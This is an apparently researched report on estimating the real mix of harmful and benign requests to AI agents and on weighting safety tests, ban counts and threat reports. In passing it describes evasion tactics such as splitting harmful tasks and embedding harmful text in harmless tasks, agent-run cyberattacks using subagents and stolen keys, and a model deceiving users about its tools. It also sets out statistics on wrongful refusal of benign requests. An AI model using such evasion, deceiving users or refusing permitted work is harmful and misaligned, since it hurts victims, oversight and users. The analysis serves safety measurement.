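# Estimating the Real Mix of Harmful and Benign Requests to AI Agents, and Weighting Safety Tests to Match

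## What the request mix is and how it can be counted

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. This one follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agent traffic by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chatbots, the older kind of product, answer questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes agents as also able to execute code, manage files and finish tasks that span several applications. When a chatbot goes along with a harmful request, somebody still has to use the text it produces, whereas an agent may carry out the harmful act itself.

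The request mix is the proportions of harmful, dual-use and benign requests in the traffic a system receives. Most requests to agents are benign, such as fixing a bug, sorting a mailbox or booking a table. A request is harmful if fulfilling it would break the stated usage policy or help someone do serious harm. A dual-use request could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and you can't tell which from the text alone.

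A usage policy lists what people may not do with a company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers harms from nerve agents and ransomware down to spam and plagiarism. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples for AI agents, such as building websites that mimic legitimate ones, rigging online polls, click farming and flooding crisis helplines. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* has a similar list for ChatGPT agent, which includes fake storefronts and false reviews.

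Companies enforce these rules partly with classifiers, programs that label a request or a reply as harmful or not. A harmful label is called a flag, and it may be wrong. Before release, companies also run a test suite, a fixed set of requests for which the testers have already decided what counts as a good response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes checks of this kind against the company's own policy. The most important results are the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system carries out, and the rate of wrongful refusal, which is the share of benign requests that it refuses or blocks.

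Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September 2026, is typical of such testing. Anthropic tested the model on single harmful requests in one evaluation and benign requests on sensitive topics in another, then ran longer conversations. It tested agents on malicious coding and computer-use tasks, and on dual-use and benign security work. The model rarely refused benign requests, but it handled single harmful ones somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Whether these results are good or bad for a deployment depends on how many requests of each kind it receives.

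### Why the mix changes the verdict

If a model carries out 5% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of benign ones, then on a test suite of 500 harmful and 500 benign requests it will carry out 25 harmful requests and refuse 5 benign ones. Because the first error is five times as common as the second, a reader of these results would probably ask the developers to make the model stricter.

If the same model is deployed where one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests will include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 benign ones. The model carries out about 5 of the harmful requests and refuses 999 of the benign ones, so wrongful refusals outnumber harmful compliances by roughly 200 to one. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this change in the mix of errors, since the model handles 97% of the suite correctly and 99% of the real traffic. For this model, the two kinds of error are equally common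 only when one request in six is harmful.

The mix can also reverse a choice between models. Suppose a stricter model carries out only 1% of harmful requests but refuses 3% of benign ones. On the half-harmful suite, it makes 20 errors to the first model's 30 and looks better. On the 100,000 real requests, it makes about 2,998 errors to the first model's 1,004. Switching to the stricter model prevents 4 harmful compliances but adds 1,998 wrongful refusals, about 500 for each compliance prevented. That may be a good trade-off if the 4 would have been working attacks on a hospital network, and a terrible one if they would have been fake restaurant reviews. Choosing between the models therefore requires judging how severe the harms are as well as counting the errors.

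Real models differ in this way. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A tester also can't infer one rate from the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful requests and refused 11.12% of benign ones. Airavata did worse on both measures, complying with 11.70% of harmful requests and refusing 40.70% of benign ones.

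The arithmetic holds the model's two rates fixed while the mix changes, but those rates depend on which benign and harmful requests the testers chose. The audit drew on OR-Bench, a benchmark whose benign prompts are designed to look unsafe, so an 11% refusal rate on them does not mean that Llama-3-8B refuses 11% of all ordinary questions. A suite full of borderline prompts will overstate wrongful refusals in everyday traffic, and compliance with skilful attackers may be understated if the harmful prompts are crude. A test suite therefore needs realistic requests within each group as well as the right harmful share.

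### What gets counted once

Prevalence is the share of counted units that are of a given kind. A unit is whatever is counted once, such as a request, a conversation, a tool call or an account. Changing the unit can change the prevalence several-fold even when the traffic stays the same.

The harmful share of the same traffic can correctly be given as three different figures, depending on whether requests, conversations or users are counted. If 1,000 users each send 100 requests in conversations of ten, they produce 100,000 requests and 10,000 conversations. If ten of those users each send 20 harmful requests spread over four conversations, then 200 requests (0.2%) are harmful, 40 conversations (0.4%) contain at least one harmful request, and ten users (1%) have sent harmful requests.

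Converting one figure into another requires knowing how the harmful requests cluster. The 200 harmful requests are the same throughout the table, and only their senders change.

| Who sends the 200 harmful requests | Share of requests | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 users, who send nothing else | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 users, 20 each over four conversations | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
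| 200 users, one each | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

A reader who knows only that 0.2% of requests were harmful can say that between 0.2% and 20% of these users sent one. The range is this wide because the reader doesn't know how the harmful requests cluster among users. In real traffic, too, the rate depends on whether requests or their senders are counted. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that one Anthropic safeguard triggered in 0.03% of queries but 0.1% of organizations.

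Agent activity can also be counted in tool calls, a unit that chat does not need. A tool call is one use of one tool, such as running a command or opening a page. Anthropic used this unit in its study of agents on its public API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, because it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions. Counting tool calls gives long tasks more weight than short ones. A coding job with a hundred file edits is counted a hundred times, while a task that needs one lookup is counted once.

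Counting tool calls instead of requests can greatly raise or lower the harmful share. In the example, 0.2% of requests are harmful. Suppose each benign request leads to 20 tool calls. If the agent abandons each harmful request after 2 calls, harmful requests account for about 0.02% of all tool calls. If the harmful requests are intrusion attempts of 200 calls each, they account for about 2%.

Even requests are hard to count reliably. A person can split a harmful task into requests that each seem innocent, so a reviewer who judges them one at a time will miss harm that is visible only in the whole conversation. An agent can also send instructions to subagents that treat it as their user, so a log may hold a dozen requests when a human made only one. Counting accounts is unreliable too. Anthropic's policy forbids people from opening several accounts to avoid detection, but a banned person who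 does so and returns under three names is counted as three users.

The harmful share used to weight a test suite should be counted in the same unit the suite scores. If the suite scores whole agent tasks, its designer needs the harmful share of tasks, so a published share of users or tool calls has to be converted first.

### Requests, flags, replies and harm

"Misuse" often refers to any of four quantities: the harmful requests a system receives, the requests its classifiers flag, the harmful replies it gives, and the harm people suffer. These can differ by orders of magnitude and may not rise and fall together.

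The request mix describes the harmful requests a system receives. Nobody observes these directly, because someone or something has to judge every request first. They also include tester traffic, meaning harmful-looking requests from evaluators, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weak points) and researchers who intend no harm. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups of actions in its agent study were security evaluations, which its method did not distinguish from real use. A company should count such requests if it wants to know what its filters must handle, but exclude them if it wants to know how many people intend harm.

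Flagged requests are the ones a classifier picked out, so they include some benign requests and miss some harmful ones. When harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier's flags can be mostly false alarms. Moderation classifiers are also only moderately accurate. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 600 model replies and then ran several moderation classifiers on them. The better ones agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time, and others fell below 73%. When the team embedded harmful passages in longer harmless text, the detection rate of four external safeguards dropped by at least 25 percentage points.

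A company may also flag benign requests deliberately. Anthropic's policy states that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and its September system card says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. The card uses "false positives" only for uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A benign request that Anthropic chose to block therefore does not count as a false positive, even though the sender was wrongly refused. As a result, a false-positive rate published under this definition will underestimate wrongful refusals.

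The number of harmful replies depends on the whole system, including its filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the website deeplearning.ai, describes how this worked for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers screened each prompt, and a flagged prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, while API users got a refusal. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful. If a filter stops 80 of those 100 and the model carries out 5% of the remaining 20, the system gives one harmful reply, whereas the model without the filter would give five. That estimate of one may be too low if the 20 requests passed the filter because their senders had disguised them well, since the same disguise may also work on the model.

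Models can also give harmful replies to harmless requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), counted bad behaviour per assistant turn, or reply. Its categories include disallowed content, but also a model deceiving its user about the tools it used, which can happen even when the user asks an innocent question.

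Real-world harm is even further removed from the request itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, weighs a potential harm by factors that include how likely it is, how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether the model's help made any difference given what is freely available. For example, a reply that repeats a warning printed on bleach bottles may break a rule without making harm any more likely.

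At the other extreme, the reply itself is the harm. *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that around New Year 2026 the chatbot Grok created sexualized images of minors and published them on X. The harm required no further step by a user. The company that supplies an agent's model often cannot see whether the agent's actions took effect, so agents are not clearly closer to Grok than to the bleach bottle, even though they act. For example, Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades its models ordered on the API ever went through.

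### Why intent is hard to read, and why policies differ

Counting harmful and benign requests requires telling them apart, which often can't be done from the text alone. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The log looks the same whether the user is running a phishing scam or just finds it awkward to ask an associate for money.

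Anthropic's constitution illustrates the request mix with an exercise in which 1,000 different users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and a few may mean harm. The model cannot tell them apart, so its answer works as a policy toward all 1,000. Anthropic thinks it is fine to explain which products not to mix and why. But it wants the model to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use the help to hurt others.

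Even a better classifier could not find a true label for a dual-use request in its words, because some people who send it mean harm and others don't, usually in unknown proportions. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 senders in the exercise mean harm. A rater who marks the message harmful wrongly counts 990 innocent people, while one who marks it benign misses the 10 who mean harm. If messages like this made up 1% of an agent's traffic, the choice of label alone would change the measured harmful share by one percentage point, ten times the entire 0.1% in the earlier calculation. This is a reason to report dual-use requests separately.

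Context sometimes shows whether a request is harmful. In another of Anthropic's examples, a question about whittling a knife is innocent until the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister. But people who plan harm seldom say so, and many claim a respectable purpose, which the model typically cannot verify. With agents, the deciding fact is often outside the conversation. Anthropic's policy allows an agent to look for vulnerabilities in a system only with the owner's authorization, and the commands it runs may be identical with or without that authorization. An agent may also recommend which job applicants to reject if a qualified person reviews the recommendation first and the applicants know that AI was involved. Otherwise, the same request breaks the rules.

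Attached material also makes requests hard to classify. Chu and colleagues call a task harmless if it seems to comply with the usage policy when considered apart from anything the user supplies, such as "translate this document". They combined nine such tasks with harmful texts, using 1,357 passages, and tested them on nine models. On average, translation produced a harmful reply for 51% of the passages. Whether a request to translate a weapons manual counts as harmful depends on whether the rater reads the instruction or the attachment. This problem is likely to be common with agents, since they spend much of their time on attachments.

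One option is to judge the system's output instead of guessing the sender's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a training method that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help that stays within safe limits. A model trained this way may answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the operational detail. Judging output makes harmful replies easier to define, but it does not reveal the request mix. Partial answers are neither full compliance nor refusal, so a test suite needs a way to grade them. It also needs matched cases that present the same underlying task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models this way and finds that those that look safe on average can behave inconsistently across versions or reverse their behavior after a slight change of wording.

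The harmful share also depends on each company's own usage policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from a research center on large AI models, compared ten leading developers and found that all ten published what they prohibit, but only three disclosed how they enforce those rules. The rules themselves also differ. Anthropic bans erotic chats, while Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, found in a risk assessment that xAI's Grok offers companion characters for explicit erotic roleplay. A request for erotic roleplay would therefore count toward the harmful share at Anthropic but not at xAI. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, argued in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material ends up with more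 grey areas, which suggests that a permissive policy is no easier to apply.

A single company can also change which requests it treats as harmful. With Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Requests that its safeguards would have stopped in June went through in August. It still blocked the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, because attackers use that more often. The company's current usage policy took effect only on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. A company's harmful share may therefore change from one year to the next because its users behave differently or because its rules have changed.

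A single figure for the share of requests that violate policy also combines violations of very different severity. Anthropic's policy prohibits both submitting AI-written coursework without permission and designing a pathogen. If students submitting such coursework outnumber people trying to make weapons, the figure mostly reflects academic cheating. The designer of a test suite needs a separate share for each category, along with the severity of that category.

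### Two reasons to test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Nicholas cites this definition to argue that policymakers need real usage data. Safety tests likewise serve two purposes that call for different mixes of requests, though Williams and colleagues describe them as intertwined. Testers want to forecast what will happen in deployment and how often, and to stress-test the system in situations that will almost never come up but would be serious if they did.

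A forecast requires a sample of requests in roughly the proportions the agent will receive. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests is enough for a first estimate of wrongful refusal, because a 1% rate would produce about ten cases. The same sample is nearly useless for estimating harmful compliance. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the sample contains one harmful request on average, and one trial cannot distinguish a model that complies 5% of the time from one that complies 30% of the time.

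The designer of a stress test instead deliberately includes many harmful requests, chosen for severity and difficulty. Collecting 500 harmful requests by random sampling would require drawing about 500,000 requests, whereas a designer can write or select the 500 directly. The half-harmful suite is sensible for this purpose. Its 5% result measures how often the model gives in when someone asks for something harmful, not how often people ask. The error arises only when a reader assumes that real requests have the same mix as the suite.

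A test suite can serve both purposes if its designer measures each group of requests, or stratum, separately and then weights the results by real-world shares to make the forecast. Enlarging the random sample is not enough, because even a very large sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations with new models to predict how often the models would misbehave, a method they call deployment simulation. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, rising to only about 63% with 10 million simulated conversations. When a new model comes with new tools, the old conversations may contain no request that would trigger the failure. In that case, replaying more of them will not reveal it, and someone has to write a request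 that does.

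## What enforcement counts and threat reports can tell

Turning test results into a forecast requires weighting them by the real shares of harmful and benign requests, which AI companies seldom publish. They do publish counts of banned accounts and filed child-safety reports, as well as case studies of the worst misuse they have caught. These enforcement records cover only what a company noticed and acted on.

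### How a violation becomes a published number

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company looks for violations. Several classifiers run alongside a conversation, each a Claude model prompted or trained to spot one type of harm. For images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic also uses hash matching, in which software computes a short code, or hash, from an uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Users can also report content. Sometimes another company provides the first lead, as WhatsApp did in the investigation of a Cambodia-based scam network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

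When Anthropic learns of a violation, it may warn the user or suspend or close the account. Banned users may appeal. The company publishes half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and successful appeals on its Transparency Hub web page. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts.

The count of banned accounts leaves out much of what the classifiers catch, such as requests that led only to a block or a warning. It also leaves out violations that nobody detects. Each banned account adds one to the count, whether Anthropic bans it after one harmful request or a thousand.

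The total is also a numerator without a denominator, because Anthropic does not set it against the number of accounts or requests. If there were 100 million accounts, 11.4 million bans would be about 11% of them. If there were a billion, the share would be about 1%. Either figure would still be a share of accounts. Getting from bans to the harmful share of requests takes a longer calculation:

harmful share of requests = (B × m × h) ÷ (s × R)

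Here B is the number of bans, m the share of bans that were for real misuse, h the average number of harmful requests from a misusing account, s the share of misusing accounts that the company catches, and R the total number of requests. The hub gives only B. Suppose, using invented but plausible values, that m is between 10% and 90%, h between 1 and 50, and s between 20% and 80%. Then 11.4 million bans could correspond to between 1.4 million and 2.6 billion harmful requests, an 1,800-fold range even before dividing by R. This range also assumes that the accounts a company misses behave like the ones it catches.

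### Anthropic's series of bans

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the first period in the series. The number of bans fell in the next half-year, then doubled, then rose almost eightfold.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals upheld | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
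| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In every period there were only three to five appeals for every hundred bans. In the latest one, about one appeal in ten succeeded, roughly three times the earlier rate. This success rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of all bans that were mistaken, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Someone who knows they broke the rules has less reason to appeal, which would make the estimate too high. But some innocent users will move to another product instead of appealing, and reviewers may turn down appeals that deserved to succeed, which would make it too low.

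If the successful appellants were the only people wrongly banned, 42,000 bans were mistaken, or 0.4% of the total. If the 10.6% applied to every banned account, about 1.2 million were. It is also unclear why the share rose. Detection may have become less precise as Anthropic banned more people, reviewers may have become more lenient, or the company may have reversed one large batch of mistaken bans. Appeals decided in one half-year may also concern bans from the half-year before.

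The stated grounds for a ban changed partway through the series. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its Usage Policy. From the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. A programmer in an unsupported country who asks Claude to fix a web page breaks the region policy without asking for anything harmful. Anthropic tightened that policy in September 2025. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it said that companies from restricted regions, including China, were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

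So the series can't show a trend in misuse. But the new grounds don't by themselves explain the 11.4 million, since Anthropic listed the same grounds for the previous half-year, when it banned 1.45 million accounts. For the new grounds to explain the increase, Anthropic would have to have started enforcing them much more strictly in 2026. It may also have banned people on these grounds before it listed them, in which case the break in the series is smaller than it looks.

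Growth could explain a good part of the rise in bans. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) reported that paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, according to card transactions of about 28 million US consumers. Revenue grew faster. The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) imply about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was at least as high as in the third, half-yearly revenue rose at most about sixfold, while bans rose eightfold. If bans rose in proportion to revenue, growth would explain most of the increase. That assumption is doubtful, because many banned accounts may never have paid anything.

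Returning users could also inflate the count. In its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that some customers come back through replacement accounts (reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026).

Better detection would also raise the number of bans, even if misuse stayed the same. According to the S-1, the company expanded detection in August and September 2026. This came too late to affect the 11.4 million, but it should by itself raise the next count. Mistaken bans probably explain less, since about 10 million bans would still be correct even if 10.6% of them were wrong. More misuse may well be part of the explanation, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed without a breakdown of bans by reason.

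The S-1 contains one figure with a denominator. Customers whose use broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. The harmful share of requests is probably well below 5%, but this figure doesn't prove it. As EconoTimes reported, the figure includes customers who broke commercial terms, and it seems to count everything those customers paid before Anthropic restricted them, including for harmless work. It also gives heavy users more weight. A company in an unsupported region that runs coding agents all day could count for more than thousands of people who each sent one harmful chat message. Undetected violations would make the figure too low, and Anthropic expects the estimate to change as its monitoring improves.

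### Child-safety reports

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. Counts of these reports are hard to compare because the units and detection methods keep changing. They should otherwise be easier to compare than bans, since they cover one kind of harm and its definition depends less on each company's own policy.

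Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026, it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and the total was 15,079. Until mid-2025 it described only hash matching, which finds images that are already known. It later added classifiers, which can find new ones. In the first half of 2026, hash matching still produced 12,614 of the reports, while the classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. If reports and pieces of content are roughly equivalent, hash matching alone found two and a half times as much as all methods had in the previous half-year, so the new classifier is not the main reason for the latest increase.

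Anthropic says this detection covers material that users upload to its own products. That description doesn't include agents that other companies build on the API, so the count is a poor guide to agents.

The growth in OpenAI's child exploitation reporting depends heavily on whether one counts reports or pieces of content. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI filed 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold but pieces of content only 23-fold, because the average report went from covering more than three pieces to about one. OpenAI also notes that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplemental reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597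 reports for the first half of 2026.

xAI (2026), the company behind Grok, said in a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley that it had submitted over 135,000 reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 so far in 2026. Social networks file far more. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Meta made nearly 11 million reports in 2025 from across its platforms. That is over half of the 21.3 million that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives for all senders. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Meta's AI products from its figure. Google publishes its count without stating what share relates to AI, according to Ars Technica.

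ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*, a news summary, puts the number of 2025 child exploitation reports linked to generative AI at 1.5 million. That is 7% of the total, but it isn't a count of requests to AI systems. For instance, a report could involve an AI-made image that somebody posted on a social network.

A high count may also mean that a company looks harder, or that it reports carelessly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) quotes a letter in which NCMEC complained that companies tout their totals but "fail to disclose that millions of reports lack basic information". According to the Washington Times, the chat platform Discord reported images of adults and of animal abuse as child exploitation, so these reports are closer to flags than to confirmed cases.

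### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services in the European Union to publish their moderation figures on standard templates, which break actions down by type of violation, how the company detected it and what the company did. This breakdown is more detailed than a total number of bans, and researchers could use it, with care, to estimate the mix of violations.

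Anthropic's first such report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act. The company says the templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers users in the EU for all of 2025. It lists the services included as ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalog of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The API is not listed, so the figures presumably exclude most agents that other companies run on OpenAI's models.

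OpenAI counts actions, not users or pieces of content. Removing a piece of content and closing the account count as two actions. OpenAI also counts warnings as service suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. It lists user complaints under the category the complainant chose, even if reviewers later chose a different one or found no violation. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable across services or time periods.

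OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total of banned accounts to compare with Anthropic's. The company counts networks in its threat reports instead. It disrupted and reported over 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google says it disables malicious Gemini accounts.

| Company | Published figure | What it covers | What is missing for a rate |
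|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million bans, January–June 2026 | Breaches of usage policy, terms of service and region policy | Number of accounts; bans by ground |
| Anthropic | 15,079 reports to NCMEC, January–June 2026 | Mostly hash matches on its own products | Number of uploads; API traffic |
| OpenAI | 126,597 reports to NCMEC, January–June 2026 | Child abuse material and endangerment on its platforms | Number of users involved; total traffic |
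| OpenAI | Over 40 networks, February 2024–October 2025 | Operations that it disrupted and reported publicly | Accounts and requests per network |
| xAI | Over 135,000 reports to NCMEC in 2025 | All reports by the company | Total traffic |
| Meta | Nearly 11 million reports to NCMEC in 2025 | All its platforms | The share from AI products |
| Google | Reports to NCMEC | The company's reports as a whole | The share related to AI |

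None of these figures can provide the share of harmful requests needed to weight a test suite. To estimate it more accurately, a company would have to sample its traffic and judge which requests are harmful, as some have done for chat.

### What threat reports add

A threat report describes operations that a company's investigators found and stopped. The investigators have studied each case closely, so the evidence of misuse is much stronger than for an average ban. However, the reports cover only a few hand-picked cases.

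The fullest recent example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, covert attempts to sway public opinion, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

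The cyber cases are the most useful for someone testing agents, because in most of them Claude did much of the work itself. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents prepared and sent phishing emails, and the human operator stepped in mostly to adjust their instructions. Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates, ran another operation that targeted about 50 organizations. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel, and saved records let each session continue where the last had stopped. In a breach by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, the attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

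A test suite made of single harmful prompts would miss most of this. These operations ran for days or weeks, and many of their steps would look ordinary on their own. The Chinese-speaking group had 13 agents collecting material on a schedule from websites, including public US military and contract pages. A journalist or market analyst might ask for the same thing. One ShinyHunters attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A suite could reproduce these conditions with long tasks, work handed to subagents, and steps that are harmful only because of their purpose or target.

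The cases also show a weakness in counting by account. Some attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and one hacktivist campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. Their requests appear under the customer's account, mixed with the customer's own. A count of bad accounts will either miss such an attack or wrongly include the victim's account.

None of this gives rates. Suppose a threat report describes ten cyber cases and two biological ones. If the company publishes every biological case it finds but only one cyber case in a thousand, the true numbers are 10,000 and 2, and cyber misuse is 5,000 times as common instead of five times. Nobody outside the company knows what share of each kind of case it publishes, and those shares can change from one report to the next, so a growing number of published cases in an area doesn't show that misuse there is growing. The seven areas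 also leave out common, minor violations such as spam and academic cheating, which may well outnumber all the violations in those areas.

A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The models' safeguards may well explain this, as Anthropic suggests. But the models were also new for part of the period, so attackers had less time to misuse them and investigators had less time to detect it.

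OpenAI's reports have the same limits but often include the model's answers. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. The models wrote many of the social media comments the operators requested but refused to produce personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When asked to propose a system for monitoring public opinion, ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data and nothing on how to collect it. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. A test that scores such an operation only as a success or a failure would miss most of these details, and counting the requests would greatly overstate the harm.

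A single company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on wider evidence: misuse of Gemini, Google's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organizations after a break-in. Investigations for victims can uncover misuse that an AI company's classifiers missed, but only when the victim notices the attack and calls for help.

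Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) comes closest in this literature to giving proportions. It analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

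These percentages describe only the 832 accounts. Anthropic picked them because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, and accounts that do more leave more detail. The later and more complicated stages of an attack are therefore probably overrepresented, and part of the rise in risk could come from better records. For scale, Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. A test designer with no better data could use the 67% and 6.5% as a rough first guide to what share of cyber tests should cover preparation and movement inside a network, respectively. Neither figure helps estimate how many of an agent's requests are cyberattacks.

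## What companies' studies of their own chat traffic found

Ban counts and threat reports are based on misuse that a company has already caught. To learn how common a problem is, a company has to take a random sample of all its traffic, including conversations it had not flagged. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this for chat. Most of the serious problems they looked for appeared in well under 1% of messages, replies or conversations. Neither company has used these samples to publish the share of requests that are harmful, which is the figure a test designer most wants.

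### Measuring conversations that nobody reads

Millions of conversations are too many for people to read, and users could reasonably object to employees reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic avoids both problems by having Claude read the conversations and show analysts only summaries of large groups of them.

Clio begins with a random sample of conversations. For each one, a model answers a fixed question, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the answers into clusters. A model writes a title and a short description for each cluster. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a last check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts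 see only the remaining clusters and their sizes. In a sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, web and mobile app development made up just over 10%. Running 100,000 conversations through Clio cost about $49.

To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Harm is harder to judge than topic, and even for topics this accuracy is enough only for common ones. If one in fifty of the misplaced 6% landed in a category that holds 0.1% of traffic, that category would contain more wrong entries than right ones.

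Anthropic also uses Clio for enforcement, with the minimum cluster size switched off and the results linked to accounts. This can reveal misuse that no single conversation would show. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be an automated spam network.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the team compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures were correlated (r = 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only 31% of the conversations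 in a cluster of "unconstrained" roleplay on sensitive themes. The team treated the model's scores as the truth, so some of these mismatches may be the model's mistakes. Still, the classifiers' errors depend on the subject, so a flag rate could be too high for a coding assistant and too low for a fiction app.

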